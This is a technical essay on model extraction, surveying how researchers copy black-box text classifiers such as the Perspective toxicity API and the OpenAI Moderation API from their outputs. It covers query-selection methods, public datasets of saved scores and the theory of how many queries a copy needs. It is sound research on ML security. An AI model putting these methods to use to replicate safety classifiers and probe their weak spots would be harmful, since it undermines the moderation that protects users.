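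Gehman and colleagues published the scores along with the texts. The version in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 99,442 examples, with fields for attributes such as insult and identity attack. Leong and colleagues set aside 10,000 examples for evaluation and trained on the other 90,000 or so. They report no new queries for the training set, and they dropped evaluation prompts that had no published score. They evidently made the copy without querying Perspective, using scores that another team had collected three years earlier. Collecting 90,000 scores themselves would have taken one hour at 25 queries a second, or 25 hours at one query a second.

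Leong and colleagues made their copy by training DeBERTa-v3-large, a pre-trained encoder from Microsoft, to minimise the KL divergence between its scores and Perspective's. Perspective had a different design. Gehman and colleagues describe the 2020 model as a convolutional network whose scores Jigsaw had calibrated by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls but can have steps and flat stretches. A copy trained on calibrated scores has to learn this curve too.

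On the 10,000 held-out examples, the copy reached 94.87 per cent accuracy. The test treated Perspective's own answers as correct, so the figure measures the copy's fidelity to Perspective. The two gave different verdicts on about 513 texts.

How good this is depends on how many of the test texts were toxic, and the paper doesn't say whether they were prompts or whole sentences. Of the 9,907 prompts with scores, 7,785 scored below 0.5, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would have agreed with Perspective on 78.6 per cent of them. If the test used prompts, the copy eliminated about three quarters of that program's disagreements with Perspective. About half the whole sentences were toxic by design, so if the test used those, the program would have agreed on about 50 per cent, and the copy eliminated about nine tenths of the program's disagreements.

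The other reported figure, an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.54 per cent, is easier to interpret. It is the probability that the copy gives a higher score to a random text that Perspective labels toxic than to a random text that Perspective labels not toxic. A program that gave every text the same score would get 50 per cent, whatever the share of toxic texts. Gehman and colleagues report an AUROC of 97 per cent for Perspective itself, measured against human ratings. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model's answers are easier to learn than people's.

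Neither figure shows how close the copy's scores are to Perspective's. If Perspective scored a text 0.95 and the copy scored it 0.55, the two would still agree on the label. An auditor who wanted to reproduce exact scores would also need the average difference between the copy's scores and Perspective's, which Leong and colleagues don't report. They call the copy "not entirely precise" and note that it more often missed toxicity in the output of two rival methods.

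The copy scored 27,000 texts a second, more than 1,000 times the API's usual rate and fast enough to score 2.2 million texts in less than a minute and a half. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where its page lists the training file and shows 124 downloads in a month. It reproduces the version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues queried, without any changes that Jigsaw has made since 2020.

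### Which choices matter most

Leong and colleagues trained one copy in one way, so their result doesn't show which of their choices mattered. Oliynyk and colleagues varied these choices systematically, but they studied image classifiers. They trained three target classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in 180 ways, changing the copy's design, the images, the number of queries and the method of choosing them. The targets returned only labels.

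The table shows the fidelity of copies of their most accurate target, the network ResNet-34. In these runs, the copiers sent it photographs from its own training set. SimpleNet is a smaller network that started with random weights. The two ResNets started with weights from training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

| Copy | Starting weights | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
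|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | random | 48.2% | 79.3% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | pre-trained | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-34 | pre-trained | 81.8% | 92.7% | 96.8% |

The starting model made the biggest difference when queries were scarce. Both pre-trained copies did better with 1,000 queries than SimpleNet did with 10,000, but by 45,000 queries the gap had shrunk to between five and seven points. Part of the gap may be due to SimpleNet's design rather than its lack of pre-training, since the study didn't test a pre-trained SimpleNet or a ResNet copy that started from random weights. ImageNet also contains many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so pre-training on it gives a copy a bigger head start than a general text encoder has on toxicity.

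A copier who can get a pre-trained model has little reason to train from scratch, even if the target was trained that way, because pre-trained copies did better than SimpleNet copies against such targets. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless advise copiers to train the copy in the same way as the target. They base this on the SimpleNet copies, which did better against targets trained from scratch than against other targets.

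Matching the target's architecture mattered much less. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copy slightly outperformed a ResNet-34 copy, even though the target was a ResNet-34. The ResNet-34 copy did better as the number of queries grew. The researchers conclude that copiers should choose the copy's size based on the amount and difficulty of their data, not the target's size. The DeBERTa copy is consistent with this, since it is a transformer that reproduced a convolutional network.

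The choice of pictures mattered more. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-18 copies of the same target reached 95.4 per cent fidelity when trained on the target's own training photographs, 91.8 per cent on similar photographs and 74 per cent on artificial pictures. Active learning on the artificial pictures raised fidelity by about five percentage points at 10,000 queries, but at smaller budgets it made little difference or lowered fidelity.

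The study also found that more accurate targets are easier to copy. When copy and target had the same architecture and the copier made 45,000 queries, fidelity was 90.6, 93.5 and 96.8 per cent for targets with accuracies of 91.8, 93.6 and 97.1 per cent respectively. The copies gave the same answer as the target on 95 to 98 per cent of the pictures the target classified correctly, but on only 21 to 51 per cent of those it got wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, although a pre-trained copy of SimpleNet slightly exceeded it in one of their runs, reaching 91.95 per cent fidelity when the target's accuracy was 91.76 per cent.

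One likely reason is that the copiers used the target's own training photographs. The target probably made few mistakes on these, so the copies had few mistakes to learn from. One copy was more accurate than its target, at 96.7 per cent against 93.6. Perspective's mistakes may be easier to copy because many follow a pattern, such as a high score for a harmless mention of an identity, and a copier can deliberately collect examples of that pattern. The image study did not test mistakes of this kind. If its result does carry over to text, a copy will be worst at reproducing the errors that an auditor wants to study.

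## Which texts to send, and where scored texts already exist

In image experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, using artificial pictures instead of the target's own training photographs lowered the copy's fidelity by more than 20 percentage points. Someone copying a text classifier has a similar choice, ranging from random strings of words to the comments that the target's customers send. Sometimes the copier doesn't need to send anything, because researchers have already published texts with the target's scores.

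### Random words

Nonsense text is the easiest to get, since it takes only a list of words. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested how well it works for copying a model. They retrained the large version of BERT for four tasks as targets, then trained a second BERT on each target's answers. They trained some copies on real Wikipedia text and others on random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary. The sentiment classifier rated one random string, "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", negative with 77 per cent confidence.

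Three of the tasks needed slightly more structured texts. For the task of judging how two sentences relate, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For the two question-answering tasks, they built nonsense questions out of words from the passage.

The table gives accuracy first and fidelity second for each copy. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

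| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| relation between two sentences | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| finding an answer in a passage* | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
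| yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% / 84.7% |

*Scored by F1, which measures how far the words of two answers overlap.

The sentiment task is the closest to toxicity classification because it assigns one of two labels to a single short text. Random words worked almost as well as real sentences there, but only because the copier sent so many queries. With a tenth of the queries, accuracy was 75.9 per cent for the copy trained on random words and 89.6 per cent for the copy trained on Wikipedia.

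Nonsense texts work because the copy and the target both start from BERT, which already has useful representations of English words such as "finance" and "protection". The copier only has to learn how the target uses them.

Krishna and colleagues checked this on the question-answering task with a smaller network that had no such pre-training. It reached an F1 of 79.5 when trained on real questions and the target's answers, 58.9 with Wikipedia passages and nonsense questions, and 55.9 with random words throughout. The two models don't have to start from the same encoder. XLNet, a stronger pre-trained model, learned more from BERT's answers to random words than another BERT did. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, give further evidence that pre-training matters. They trained their copies from scratch, and sending 100,000 random texts to a classifier of film reviews produced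 a copy with 53 per cent fidelity, hardly better than chance.

Some nonsense questions train better copies than others. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering targets that differed only in their random starting values. The five mostly agreed on real questions (an average F1 of 90.4 between pairs) but much less on random words (41.2). Copies trained on the nonsense questions that all five answered the same way were clearly better, probably because the other answers depended on chance differences in training. These questions still weren't meaningful to people, as three annotators gave the targets' answer to only 22 or 23 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent of real questions.

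### Text like the customers' own

Perspective's customers send it comments from news sites and forums. A copier can collect comments from the same kinds of places, and a request to score one of them looks like any other request. For attacks on language APIs in general, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* (2026) treats each query as plausible on its own, so an owner has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

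Queries also make a better copy when they resemble the target's training text. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) copied a film-review classifier using 320 queries drawn at random from one of three collections. Wikipedia sentences gave 63.2 per cent fidelity, short extracts from other film reviews 76.5 per cent, and the target's own training reviews 84.7 per cent.

The best-known sceptical study of copying also shows that the choice of inputs matters. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked whether the threat was real or a "boogeyman". They repeated an attack called Knockoff Nets, which sends a classifier general photographs whatever its subject. With 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, their copies of five image classifiers had accuracies between 53.5 and 94.8 per cent, compared with 71.1 to 98.1 per cent for the targets. When they instead sent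 retinal scans to the four classifiers that had nothing to do with eyes, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9 and 41.9 per cent.

Even a broad collection can leave some labels rare. One of the five targets classified pictures of animals and vehicles, and it seldom labelled the ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse". The copy recognised 84 per cent of deer and 79 per cent of horses, while the target recognised 95 and 96 per cent.

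For a toxicity rater this is only a modest obstacle. Atli and colleagues themselves concluded that a copier who knows the task and has enough similar data can be very effective and "virtually undetectable". Anyone who wants to copy Perspective can learn the task from its documentation and download millions of comments. The obstacle is larger for a classifier of, say, a bank's complaint letters, because outsiders have no such letters to send.

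But toxic comments may be as scarce in a copier's collection as deer were in ImageNet. If they are as rare there as in the web text behind RealToxicityPrompts, 10,000 random texts would include about 200 of them. Public comment pages also lack the comments that moderators have removed. When Dai and colleagues sent randomly chosen text to an online hate-speech detector, one label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. A copier who wants both kinds of comment therefore has to search for the rarer kind.

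### Letting the copy choose the next query

Active learning uses a half-trained copy to decide what to ask next. ActiveThief, the procedure that Pal and colleagues developed, starts with a large pool of public text without labels, in their case about 80,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Suppose the budget is 20,000 queries. On their settings, the copier reserves 4,000 for checking the copy during training and spends the rest as follows:

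1. Send 2,000 sentences chosen at random and store the answers.
2. Train a copy on all the answers collected for training so far.
3. Run the copy on every remaining sentence in the pool. This uses no queries, because the copier owns the copy.
4. Send the target the 1,400 sentences about which the copy is least certain.
5. Train a new copy from scratch on the enlarged transfer set and return to step 3, until ten rounds have used up the budget.

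The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the copy gives a comment the score q, its entropy is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

This is the same expression that gave the minimum loss of 0.500 for a score of 0.8. It is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

Take a round with five candidate comments, all invented, and enough budget to send two of them:

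| Comment | Copy's score | Entropy | Sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opens at ten. | 0.02 | 0.098 | no |
| Typical politician, all talk. | 0.48 | 0.692 | yes |
| What a load of rubbish. | 0.55 | 0.688 | yes |
| You people are pathetic. | 0.91 | 0.303 | no |
| Get lost, you stupid idiot. | 0.97 | 0.135 | no |

The copier sends the second and third comments. The copy scores both close to its decision boundary, so the target's labels are likely to move that boundary. If the target labels the politician comment toxic, the next copy will probably score similar sneers higher. The target will almost certainly label the last comment toxic, so the copier would learn little from sending it.

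The rule's weakness is that it passes over comments the copy scores confidently but wrongly. If the copy gives a veiled insult a score of 0.02, the copier will not send that comment while there are others with less certain scores.

Pal and colleagues also tested K-center, a rule that favours variety. It picks the candidate whose predicted score is farthest from its nearest neighbour among the texts already sent, adds that candidate to the list and repeats. From the same five comments, it makes the opposite choice. If the copier already has answers for comments that the copy scores 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, K-center picks the comment at 0.02 first (0.08 from its nearest neighbour) and then the one at 0.97 (0.07 away).

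On text, both rules beat random selection in 14 of 15 tests (three tasks at five budgets each), but by only about two percentage points on average. With 10,000 queries to the film-review classifier, fidelity was 71.7 per cent with random selection, 73.5 with uncertainty and 77.7 with K-center. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks by leveraging public data* (2019), an earlier version of the work, included a harder task, sorting questions into six types. The rules helped more there, raising fidelity at 30,000 queries from 60.4 per cent to 69.2 with uncertainty and 71.8 with K-center. On images, uncertainty did worse than random selection in six of 15 tests.

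These targets returned only labels. Entropy is a poorer guide when the API returns scores, because the copy and the target may both score a comment 0.50. The copy would then learn nothing from that comment, even though its entropy is at the maximum. Entropy is also highest at a score of 0.5, so a copier who cares about verdicts at a threshold of 0.7 should instead look for comments that the copy scores near 0.7.

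### Filtering for relevance and variety

ActiveThief needs a reasonable first copy before it can choose useful texts. If the budget is a few hundred queries and nearly all the texts in the pool are harmless, the first copy may be trained on no toxic examples. MeaeQ avoids this problem by choosing the texts before sending any.

Dai and colleagues first filtered Wikipedia sentences for relevance, using a public language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They paired each sentence with the statement "This is a hate speech" and kept the sentence if the model gave at least a 95 per cent probability that the statement followed. For other targets, they changed the statement to match the service's description, for example "This is a movie review."

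The filter can leave many similar sentences, and sending them all would waste queries. In the second step, the copier therefore uses the same model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then groups the lists into one cluster per query, so a budget of 191 queries gives 191 clusters. The copier sends only the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster.

They tested this on a hate-speech classifier that returned only labels, a BERT model trained on 1,914 sentences from a white supremacist forum. The table shows the average fidelity over ten runs.

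| Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Uncertainty sampling | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| 382 | 45.1% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |

All ten copies trained on 191 random sentences had exactly the same fidelity, probably because each had learned to give every sentence the same label. MeaeQ's lead over uncertainty sampling shrank from 23 points to two as the number of queries tripled, presumably because uncertainty sampling had by then found enough hateful sentences on its own. The filter is therefore most useful to a copier who can make only a few hundred queries.

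The method also worked on a general model given a narrow job. Dai and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to detect hate speech and copied its verdicts with about 1,531 queries. Their best copy agreed with ChatGPT 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the best copy made by uncertainty sampling.

Even after filtering, encyclopaedia sentences differ from forum comments. One selected sentence describes the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele as "extremely antisemitic", which is a statement about hatred rather than an example of it. Perspective is known to make mistakes on this distinction. The original collection also mattered in the film-review tests. At 320 queries, a copy trained on MeaeQ's selection from Wikipedia reached 79.9 per cent fidelity, about five points less than one trained on a random choice of the target's own training reviews.

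Someone copying a toxicity rater can apply the same idea to real comments by scoring a few million of them with a free toxicity classifier, then sending the target equal numbers from each part of the score range. The free classifier will disagree with the target on many comments, but it only has to get the rarer kinds into the transfer set.

### Texts written by a model

A copier without suitable texts could ask a generative model to write them. Recent experiments with this approach have mostly used images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack in which the copier buys pictures from an image generator's API, sends them to the target and trains a copy on the answers. The copier needs no real photographs and makes relatively few queries.

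Oliynyk and colleagues also generated their artificial pictures with such a model, Stable Diffusion. They report the first attack to succeed without real data using fewer queries than the target had training examples. Earlier attacks without real data usually needed millions of queries. But they found that copiers whose pictures are simpler than the target's own tend to overestimate how good their copies are. The same could easily happen with text, since generated comments are likely to have fewer misspellings and private jokes than real ones. A copier who tests only on generated comments would not notice if the copy did worse on real ones.

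Generated text is more promising for supplying cases that a random sample of comments may contain only once or twice. A language model can write fifty harmless sentences that mention a religion, or the same insult with and without a negation, and the target's answers will show how it classifies each.

### Scores that others have published

RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied the scores for the DeBERTa copy of Perspective, is much smaller than some other collections of scored text. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) publishes three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, with scores from seven of Perspective's models for every post that contains text. It has roughly 130 million scored posts. Collecting those scores at one query a second would take more than four years.

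This collection has too much toxic text, with 37 per cent of the posts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity. Most newspaper comments are unlike 4chan posts, so a copier would do well to mix in ordinary comments. Hartmann and colleagues offer more variety, as their 5.9 million scored texts come from 77 datasets.

Combining collections scored in different years is risky because the classifier may have changed in between, and the copier would then be training on the scores of two different versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to not toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent.

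Chat logs can serve the same purpose for classifiers that check what people say to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations between users and ChatGPT, with about 2.6 million exchanges. It includes the results of running OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags harmful content, and Detoxify, a public toxicity model, on both the users' messages and the replies. The dataset first appeared under the Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licence, but *WildFeedback* (2024) lists *WildChat*'s licence as ODC-By, an open licence that requires crediting the source. A later release, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, contains 4,743,336 conversations.

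A copier has to choose the right edition of the 4.8M release, because its non-toxic version leaves out all content that either classifier flagged. A copy of the Moderation API trained on that version would get only examples that the API does not flag. The full data is also uneven. In the original WildChat, 88.5 per cent of the user messages that the API flagged were sexual, so a copy would get far fewer examples of threats or harassment. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) adds that the free chatbot used to collect the dataset mostly attracted developers and other people connected with IT.

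The 2026 dataset *sharetrawl* contains results from a newer version of OpenAI's moderation model for 1,426,296 chat messages. The model flagged 2.8 per cent of them. Users have to request access to the dataset.

Scores from one classifier are a poor substitute for another's. Zhao and colleagues found that the Moderation API flagged 6.05 per cent of users' messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent, but both flagged only 3.73 per cent. They agreed on little more than a third of the messages that at least one of them flagged. Copying Perspective therefore requires Perspective's own scores, and little time is left to collect new ones. Jigsaw handled access requests only until February 2026, and once the service closes, any new copy will have to be trained on scores that someone has already saved.

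## How many queries a copy needs

Researchers have used between a few hundred and several hundred thousand queries to copy text classifiers. The number needed depends on how good the copy must be, what the API returns, and how freely the copier can choose the inputs. The effect of choosing inputs is easiest to see in a classifier with only one feature.

### Finding a single threshold

Suppose a filter computes a number x between 0 and 1 for each comment, such as the share of its words that appear on a list of insults, and labels the comment toxic if x is at least a threshold t. The copier can also compute x, but has to find t from the labels alone. If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a copy whose threshold is off by 0.01 disagrees with the filter on 1 per cent of comments.

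A copier who sends random comments learns only that t lies between the highest value labelled not toxic and the lowest value labelled toxic. A hundred random values lie about 0.01 apart on average, so locating t to within 0.01 takes about 100 queries, and locating it to within any small error ε takes about 1/ε. A copier who wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least one value falls within 0.01 above t needs about 300 queries, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

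Binary search needs far fewer queries. The copier first sends a comment with x = 0.5. If the target calls it toxic, t is 0.5 or lower and the next query is at 0.25. Otherwise the next query is at 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains t, so seven answers narrow it to a width of 1/128, or about 0.008. Finding t to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries.

| Error in the threshold | Random comments | Binary search |
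|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 14 |

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, use this example to ask when active learning can save so many queries. With one feature, a copier who has a large collection of comments doesn't need to write new ones. They can sort the collection by x and keep sending the comment in the middle of the remaining range.

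### More features

A linear head on d numbers has a flat decision boundary in d dimensions. Theorists describe how hard such a boundary is to find using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible combination of labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three. They can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie in a row, but they can't split any set of four points in every possible way. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 385 for a head on MiniLM's 384 numbers.

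*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2018) treats copying as a form of active learning and applies its results. Locating a linear boundary takes about d/ε queries with randomly chosen inputs, where d is the number of features and ε is the error rate. Well-chosen queries can reduce this to about d · log(1/ε) if the inputs are favourably distributed. For 384 features and an error of 1 per cent, the first formula gives 38,400 queries and the second about 2,550. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theory leaves out constant factors and some logarithms.

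They also ran the faster kind of attack, with a copier that could send any list of numbers and received only labels. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features, 900 queries brought the copy's weights to within 0.0001 of the target's, with both weight vectors scaled to length 1. That is about 14 queries per weight, close to the 13.3 halvings needed to locate a single number that precisely. The attack cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. With scores instead of labels, 65 queries would have been enough to solve for the weights.

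Some input distributions rule out the faster rate. Wang and Dughmi picture the inputs as points on a circle. If 1,000 comments are arranged this way, the target's boundary can be a straight line that cuts off exactly one of them as toxic. For a copier who can send only these comments, each answer of "not toxic" eliminates just one candidate, so in the worst case the copier has to send nearly all 1,000.

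If the copier can also send points off the circle, the problem becomes easy. The toxic side of the line widens outside the circle, so the copier can find the line's direction with a few distant queries. Wang and Dughmi prove that about log(1/ε) freely chosen queries are enough in two dimensions, and cite earlier work with similar results in higher dimensions.

Being able to choose the queries doesn't always help, however. Suppose a target labels an input x toxic only if x falls within a narrow interval between 0 and 1. An answer of "not toxic" doesn't tell the copier whether the interval lies to the left or right of x, so the copier can't find it by binary search. A toxicity rater that reacts oddly to one rare phrase poses much the same problem.

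The disagreement coefficient, written θ, measures how close a case is to the circle. Many classifiers disagree with the target on at most 1 per cent of comments, but not all on the same comments. With a single threshold, the comments on which at least one of them disagrees with the target lie within 0.01 on either side of t. These make up 2 per cent of the total, twice the 1 per cent limit for any one classifier, so θ is 2, and the copier can ignore the other 98 per cent.

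On the circle, a classifier that flags a different single comment disagrees with the target on two comments in 1,000. Together, such classifiers dispute every comment, 500 times as many as any one of them does. The coefficient θ is the largest such ratio at any level of disagreement from ε upwards, and it ranges from 1 to 1/ε. Gaikwad gives the number of labels needed as roughly d · θ · log(1/ε), which is the fast rate when θ is small and the slow rate with an extra logarithm when θ is close to 1/ε.

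Copying also takes more queries when one label is rare, as "toxic" may be in a random sample of comments. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) prove a minimum for copiers who choose which points to query from a pool of m random points. If a share p of the points has the rarer label, some linear targets require roughly d/(p · log m) labels, however the copier chooses. Halving the share of toxic comments doubles this number. They conclude that choosing from a pool gives no real advantage for such targets unless the pool is exponentially large.

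The proof assumes the copier has no idea in advance which points the target will flag, but someone copying a toxicity rater can get a good idea from a free toxicity classifier.

### Choosing points when the inputs are texts

Theorists long considered freely chosen queries impractical because people had to label them, and people struggle to label artificial inputs. This objection doesn't apply to an API, which returns a label for any string. But a copier who sends text still can't choose the list of numbers that the encoder produces. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, writing about another kind of classifier, warn that an attack is unsound if no real input corresponds to the features it chooses.

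The copier can instead send the comment whose list is closest to the desired one. With a million comments and one feature, the closest will nearly always be close enough, but with 384 features it is usually still far from the desired list.

The copier can also turn a toxic comment into a harmless one word by word, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with features. If each comment has 16 words and the copier knows both labels, a binary search takes four queries to find a replacement that changes the label. This gives two texts that differ in one word and have opposite labels, and the copier can't get any closer to the boundary between them.

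Someone copying a text classifier therefore has more control over the queries than someone who sends random comments, but less than the theory of free choice assumes. Only experiments can measure how much this control helps.

### How quickly the error falls

Gaikwad measured how closely a copy matches its target as the number of labels grows, using seven tasks with two possible answers each. Four tasks use text, which the frozen encoder MiniLM-L6 turns into 384 numbers. One uses 68 features from Californian survey data on income, and two use small images of 784 pixels.

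Every target was a logistic regression. The copier drew random queries from a pool of held-out examples, trained another logistic regression on the target's answers and compared it with the target on other held-out examples. The error is the share of those examples on which the two disagreed, or 1 minus the fidelity. Each figure is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds.

In one version of the experiment, the API returned only labels. In another, it also returned a counterfactual, the nearest point with the opposite label. For the income task, Gaikwad also tested ActiveThief, which uses a half-trained copy to choose the next queries. The table gives the error for the income task.

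| Queries | Labels, random inputs | Labels, ActiveThief | Labels and nearest opposite point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

ActiveThief requires a reasonable first copy, so it didn't help at five queries, but its advantage over random inputs grew with the budget. Its error was a quarter of the error from random inputs at 1,000 queries and a twenty-fifth at 5,000. Pal and colleagues gained far less from the same method on text, where they trained whole networks rather than just a linear model.

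The next table shows how quickly the error fell when the copier sent random inputs and received only labels. Gaikwad fitted a curve on which the error is proportional to L^(−ρ), where L is the number of queries, so a larger ρ means the error falls faster. The fifth column is calculated from ρ, since halving the error takes 2^(1/ρ) times as many queries. The last column gives Gaikwad's estimate of how many times fewer queries the copier needs to reach an error of 2 per cent when the API also returns the nearest opposite point.

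| Task | Features | Target's accuracy | ρ | Queries to halve the error | Saving at 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68 | 78.6% | 0.80 | × 2.4 | over 25-fold |
| Type of question | 384 | 88.7% | 1.12 | × 1.9 | 40-fold |
| Sentiment | 384 | 83.1% | 0.60 | × 3.2 | 200-fold |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | 384 | 77.5% | 0.60 | × 3.2 | 200-fold |
| Sports news or other news | 384 | 98.1% | 0.58 | × 3.3 | about 5-fold |
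| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | 99.5% | 0.56 | × 3.4 | about 5-fold |
| T-shirt or pullover | 784 | 94.1% | 0.32 | × 8.7 | about 10-fold |

On toxicity, halving the error takes about 3.2 times as many queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 46 times as many. If a copier has reached 90 per cent fidelity with 1,000 labels, then on this curve it would need about 3,200 labels to reach 95 per cent and about 46,000 to reach 99 per cent. At one query a second, 1,000 queries take 17 minutes and 46,000 take 13 hours.

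A copier can estimate the curve for another target by training on 1,000 answers, then on 2,000, and comparing the errors. Measuring those errors requires separate test queries. With 1,000 test queries, a measured error of 2 per cent is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so copiers who want very high fidelity also need a large test set to check whether they have reached it.

The exponents depend partly on the copier's method. Gaikwad expected a value near 0.5 because logistic regression minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of disagreements. A method that found the best boundary consistent with all the labels could reach an exponent of 1, at which doubling the queries halves the error.

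The savings in the last column are less precise than they look. For the income task, Gaikwad reports a saving of more than 25-fold. Among the tested budgets, the error first fell below 2 per cent at 5,000 queries with labels alone and at 200 with the extra point, a ratio of 25. But with labels alone, the error was already down to 2.4 per cent at 1,000 queries. Interpolating between the tested budgets gives about 1,200 queries with labels alone and 180 with the extra point, a saving of between six- and sevenfold. If the same method produced the 200-fold saving for toxicity, that figure is also only a rough guide.

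### What the nearest opposite point reveals

Even 200-fold is an underestimate in another respect. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single counterfactual is enough to find a linear boundary exactly. The line from the query to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the direction of the weights. The boundary point then gives the constant.

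The target whose weights a copier recovered from the scores of three queries has weights (2, −1) and constant 0.5. A copier who now receives only verdicts sends (0, 0), which the target labels positive. The nearest point on the boundary is (−0.2, 0.1). Subtracting it from the query gives (0.2, −0.1), a tenth of the true weights. With these weights, the boundary passes through (−0.2, 0.1) if the constant is 0.05, a tenth of the true constant. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten doesn't change any verdict, so the copier knows the whole boundary after one query. The copier still can't compute the original scores, because they depend on the missing factor of ten.

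Gaikwad's copier added the extra points to the training data and fitted a logistic regression as before instead of using this calculation, so its error was still above zero after 5,000 queries.

The result depends on how the owner measures distance. If the owner uses the sum of the changes to all the features, or the largest single change, several directions can fit the same counterfactual, so Otto and colleagues need d + 1 counterfactuals, or 385 for a head on MiniLM's 384 features.

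Lenders and other owners may return counterfactuals to explain their decisions, such as by telling an applicant what income would have led to approval. The owner of a toxicity API has less reason to do so. In Gaikwad's text experiments, the nearest point with the opposite label was also just a list of 384 numbers, with no comment attached. The 200-fold reduction in queries therefore depends on an API that returns an unusual amount of information. Copying an ordinary toxicity rater that returns only labels should follow the slower curve.

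Even that curve is for a copier that uses the target's own encoder, which Gaikwad names as a limit of the text experiments. With a different encoder, the copier also has to learn how one encoder's numbers relate to the other's, and the boundary may no longer be flat. The experiments also don't cover targets whose owners have retrained the encoder.

### Declining to answer near the boundary

Gaikwad's paper is mainly about an API that sometimes gives no verdict, for instance because it passes the comment to a human moderator. The owner has to decide which comments get no verdict. If the API is allowed to abstain on 30 per cent of comments, it could abstain at random or on the comments closest to the decision boundary.

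Abstaining near the boundary works against an evader who already knows the classifier and wants approval for a barely acceptable comment, because the API approves no comments that close to it. Gaikwad simulated this on the income and question tasks, with 200 attempts under each rule and up to 50 queries per attempt. Every attempt succeeded both when the API always answered and when it abstained at random on 30 per cent of queries, but none succeeded when it abstained near the boundary.

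The comparison was uneven, though, because the evader could query only inside the region around the boundary, which contained the nearest 90 per cent of the pool. An owner who applied that rule would return no verdict for most ordinary inputs.

Abstaining near the boundary can also help someone copy the classifier, because each abstention shows that the input is close to the boundary. Random abstentions carry no information. For a linear head, an abstention near the boundary means that w · h(x) + b is near zero, which gives the copier an approximate equation in the unknown weights. Gaikwad argues that, for the hardest distributions of inputs, copying takes about d/ε queries under random abstention and only d · log(1/ε) under abstention near the boundary. For favourable distributions, the two rules require about the same number.

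Mixing the two rules gives up some protection against both the evader and the copier. If the API follows each rule half the time and the allowance is 30 per cent, the evader needs about three tries on average to get an approval (1/(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 2.9). The copier's search near the boundary takes about twice as long as it would if the API rarely abstained at random.

One weakness in the argument is that ordinary labels can also guide the binary search, along one line at a time, that produces the fast rate. If the API abstains at random, the copier can repeat the query until it gets a label. Gaikwad accepts this for a single feature, but it seems to apply equally to the search with many features. The two rules would then differ much less for a copier who can send any point. A copier who can send only texts can't repeat queries as easily, but can't run the fast search either.

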